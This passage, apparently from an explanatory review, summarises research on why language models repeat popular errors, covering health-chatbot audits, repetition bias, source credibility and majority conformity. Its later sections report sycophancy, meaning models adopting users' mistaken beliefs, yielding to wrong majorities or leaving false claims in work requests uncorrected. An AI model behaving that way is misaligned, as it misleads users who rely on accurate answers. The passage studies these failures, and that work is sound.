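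Claude lost 6.4 points and Gemini 7.4. These drops are better evidence for such an attraction, but other figures in the study cast doubt on them. Abdallah and colleagues report that when the wrong options were famous, Claude chose one of the two most famous options 50.5% of the time. All these choices must have been wrong, because the right answer in that version was always the least famous of the four. But Claude's reported accuracy of 58.7% means it was wrong only 41.3% of the time. Gemini's figures conflict in the same way, so it is unclear how large either drop was.

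The researchers also propose a correction that lowers the probability of famous options, and report that it raised accuracy by as much as 54 points. The design makes such gains easy, because a program that always chose the least famous option would score 100% on that version.

### Differences between medical topics

Common errors matter more when people act on them. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) describes an audit published in *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, researchers asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI) 50 health questions. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without medical training to choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. Half of the 250 answers were problematic, and about 20% were highly so. The chatbots nearly always answered confidently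 and refused only twice.

The auditors wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. The figure of one half is therefore not an estimate of how often people get bad medical advice from a chatbot, and the chatbots have changed since the audit. The type of question also mattered, as open-ended questions, which typically called for a list of answers, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic responses.

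The differences between topics are more useful, because the auditors tried to mislead the chatbots on all of them. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports the results on a standardised scale where lower scores are better. The chatbots did best on vaccines (−2.57) and cancer (−2.12), worse on stem cells (1.25), and worst on athletic performance (3.74) and nutrition (4.35).

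There is plenty of misinformation about vaccines and cancer, so the amount of it cannot be the whole explanation. The other people writing about a topic may matter more. Doctors and health agencies publish a great deal about vaccines, whereas much of what people read about diets and supplements comes from enthusiasts and sellers. This would fit the simulations in which models became accurate when experts wrote mostly about what they knew. But developers may also have taken more care over vaccines in post-training, and scientists agree more about vaccines than about diets. The audit did not examine the training text or post-training, so it cannot separate these explanations.

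### When every attempt gives the same wrong answer

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often a model is wrong when it gives the same answer to a medical question every time. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer each question eight times. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions (59% of the total), and the agreed answer was wrong for 100 of these (13.4%). Unanimous answers were wrong 17.7% and 22.3% of the time on two other question sets, and 79.0% of the time on a fourth, which contains expert-level questions.

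The eight answers all come from one model, so they are less independent than answers from eight doctors, and the figures do not show how often different models agree on a wrong answer. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model of the same size trained for medical reasoning, was wrong in 6.2% of its unanimous answers on MedQA.

Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to misconceptions that the model picked up from its training data, but they did not check that data. A small model might also misread a difficult case the same way each time. Wang and colleagues could detect some of the errors by retrieving documents with arguments against the unanimous answer and having the model answer eight more times. The majority changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the original answer was wrong, depending on the set of questions, but in only 3.3% to 5.5% of cases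 where it was right. On MedQA, telling the model to argue against its answer without giving it documents changed none of the majorities. The changes therefore depended on the content of the documents, but most of the wrong answers stayed the same even when the model had them.

### Repetition and credible sources

Many assistants now search the web before they answer, which gives them several texts to weigh against one another. How much a claim should gain from repetition depends on where the copies come from. Suppose that a government office and a social media user give different dates for the same event and one of them must be right. If the office is right 90% of the time and the user 70%, the office's date is about 3.9 times as likely to be correct:

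(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 3.9

This ratio falls to about 1.7 if another user independently gives the same date as the first user, but it should stay at 3.9 if the first user posts the date again.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models make this distinction. They gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, company or event. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose which version was right. Nothing in the training text could favour either version, so they could measure how much a model's choice shifted when they named the sources. Eleven of the models gave more weight to government agencies and newspapers than to private individuals and social media users.

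Repetition reversed this preference. When the same table from one social media user appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over a single table from a government agency, an average shift of 30 percentage points. Two copies from two different users shifted the preference by 34 points. But when a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the agency's table. The models therefore responded mainly to the number of copies and hardly at all to the number of sources.

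Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. Telling the models to consider the sources and ignore mere repetition reduced the effect but usually did not remove it. Schuster and colleagues had more success with one small model, where a similar instruction combined with further training reduced the effect by up to 79%. The bias is therefore not an unavoidable result of how transformers work. The models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. A reasoning model might do better if it first noted that both copies came from the same user.

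How often a model follows a majority can also depend on who belongs to it. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a group of up to nine experts, friends or other language models had all given the same answer. Each group's answer was right half the time. On questions about a short passage, the models followed nine wrong experts 36.5% of the time but nine wrong language models 16.0% of the time. On multi-step reasoning questions, the figures were 39.0% and 15.5%. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

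The models already got 10% to 12% of the questions about passages wrong without any group's answer, so nine friends or nine language models made little difference. The other groups were just as large as the group of experts, so the experts' influence cannot come from their number alone. On the questions about passages, the models sometimes accepted the experts' word over the evidence in the prompt, although trusting experts is generally sensible and the models could not know that these experts were no more reliable than a coin toss.

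### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe, has a different origin from the repetition of popular errors. It arises in post-training, when human judges choose between answers. Suppose a user writes that cracking her knuckles has given her arthritis and asks how to treat it. A judge who shares her belief, or who finds it rude to correct her, will prefer an answer that accepts her explanation. If this happens often, the model learns to agree with users on other subjects too, even when they make mistakes that hardly anyone else makes.

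*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) summarises this usual explanation, then questions part of it. The researchers took questions that Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 had answered correctly, and added a statement supporting a wrong answer. If the models' main tendency were to please the user, they should have changed their answers most often when the statement came from the user. They changed them far more often when it came from an expert or a reference work. The user had more influence than an unknown third party, but when the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, the models gave the source's answer more often than the user's.

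The researchers also varied whether the models expected the user to read the answer and perhaps respond, or expected only an independent grader to see it. The user's mistaken belief influenced the models about equally in both conditions. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a failure of the useful ability to revise an answer in response to new information. The models revise their answers when they should, but they also do so when the only new information is that the user disagrees.

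Sycophancy may still have something to do with approval despite these results, because training can instil a habit that persists when nobody is there to approve. The experiments are better evidence of how sycophancy works in a finished model than of how it arose.

They also show why sycophancy is hard to remove. In a further test, the model had first got half of the questions wrong, and on those the user or a credible source then supplied the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted the credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, so it often kept a wrong answer that it should have changed. Telling models not to be sycophantic also made them less responsive to credible sources. In open models, switching off a small set of weights that supported sycophancy had the same side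 effect. A model may therefore score low for sycophancy only because it rarely changes its answers.

### Right answers that a model does not give

A model that agrees with a false claim may still be able to recognise it as false. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, first presented on their own and then included in routine work requests. The models had little difficulty with the claims on their own, and GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of them. In the work requests, GPT-5.1 let through 89.6% of the claims it had corrected before. The figure was 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus, the best of the eight.

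These rates need some caution. An instruction in the requests discouraged unrequested comments, so a model that kept quiet was partly doing as it was told. Chen and colleagues also tried up to ten versions of the request for each claim. If one failure was enough for a claim to count, the rates overstate how often a single request would have this effect.

The researchers examined Qwen3.5-9B's internal states to test whether it still recognised the errors. Its states at the false claim were almost identical in the two conditions, and so was a measure of the probability it assigned to the wording. They conclude that the model registers the error in both cases, but similar states would be expected whenever a model reads the same sentence twice, whether or not it notices anything wrong. A causal intervention gives better evidence. Adding a single direction to the model's activations made it correct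 58.2% of the claims it had previously let pass. One direction could not have supplied the facts needed to correct so many different claims, so the model must already have had them.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied models that give in to a majority. A model first completes a sentence about the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a church in Barcelona. To answer "Madrid", it has to work out that the country is Spain. Three other agents then say "Rome", without mentioning Spain or Italy, and the model answers again. The four models tested gave in 8% to 90% of the time.

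The researchers used a readout much like the one that detected "spider" in the question about the animal that spins webs. In models that had switched to "Rome", they checked whether "Spain" was among the 100 words that the activations favoured most. In certain layers of Qwen3.5-4B, the original country or city was among those words more often than an unrelated one, by 85 percentage points. The difference was 22 and 24 points in two other models, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers hid each model's earlier answer from it, the difference was at least 25 points in all four.

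The experiment shows that the models still worked out a fact that leads to "Madrid", which they could do from the question alone. The readout also detected the country behind the majority's answer, in this example Italy, so a model can apparently represent what leads to both answers. This does not show that the models privately believed the answer was Madrid. An earlier attempt to read the preferred answer itself had failed, even when the researchers knew that the model was stating a different one on instruction, and no experiment has yet shown that a model regards one of the answers as its own.

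### The average of the internet

Zhicheng Lin rejects some critics' description of language models as "the average of the internet" because a model learns how probable different answers are in different contexts, not a single average answer. Taken literally, the phrase is wrong. If half of all writers say that a bridge opened in 1932 and half say 1942, a model will not average the dates and answer 1937. Lin attributes the bland style of many assistants largely to companies' choices, such as using a low temperature and training models to favour generic phrasing.

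This is a good reply to the claim that such output is mathematically inevitable, but it is less effective against the worry that models repeat popular errors. A mistake that most writers share is the most probable answer, not an average, and changing the temperature does not correct it. It may help more to word the question as a specialist would.

Most of Lin's examples of going beyond common opinion rely on tools outside the model. GPT-4 gave more accurate answers when it could use search results. PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads scientific papers, answered questions about the literature with a precision of 85.2%, compared with 73.8% for human experts. AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with a program that scores its proposals, improved on the best known solutions to several mathematical problems. These examples support Lin's argument that people should judge the whole system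 and not just the model inside it, but they do not show that a model would reject a popular error on its own. The chess models outplayed the people they had learned from without outside help, but only because those people made different mistakes.

Access to other sources doesn't fully solve the problem either. If a search returns six pages that copied the same wrong date and one that gives the right date, a model that counts copies may give the same wrong date it would have given without searching. Lin treats blandness as a matter of choice, but those choices can affect what people write. Lin cites a study in which readers judged stories written with a language model's help to be more creative individually, but the stories were also more alike.

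### Questions with no agreed answer

Lin concedes that searching for better answers works best when a program can score them, and less well when people disagree about what counts as a good answer. People often disagree in this way about moral and political questions. Nobody can check the answer in these cases, so it makes little sense to ask whether the majority is mistaken in the way it is about knuckles. Researchers can still study whose view a model gives and how easily that view changes.

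Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment also included 300 moral judgements. When nine experts disagreed with the dataset's answer, the models sided with the experts 63.9% of the time, compared with 38.7% when the nine were language models. The models followed the experts much more often here than on the factual questions, perhaps because they were less certain to begin with. When shown no group's answer, their agreement with the dataset ranged from 62% to 87%. Siding with the experts was not necessarily a mistake, because a reasonable person could dispute the dataset's answers.

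A model's answer to such a question may also reflect the views of the company that trained it, or of the government that regulates the company, rather than those of the majority or the user. According to Lin, when users ask about Taiwan's political status, the official app for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, refuses to answer or gives the Chinese government's position. Part of this behaviour comes from filters in the app and part from the model's weights. Because DeepSeek published the weights, other groups have retrained the model to answer questions it used to refuse.

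A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a settled question as a matter of opinion. The BMJ Open audit paid particular attention to answers that gave scientific and unscientific claims equal standing. An answer that presents two sides on whether vaccines cause autism may accurately describe what people say, but it would mislead a parent who wants to know whether they do.
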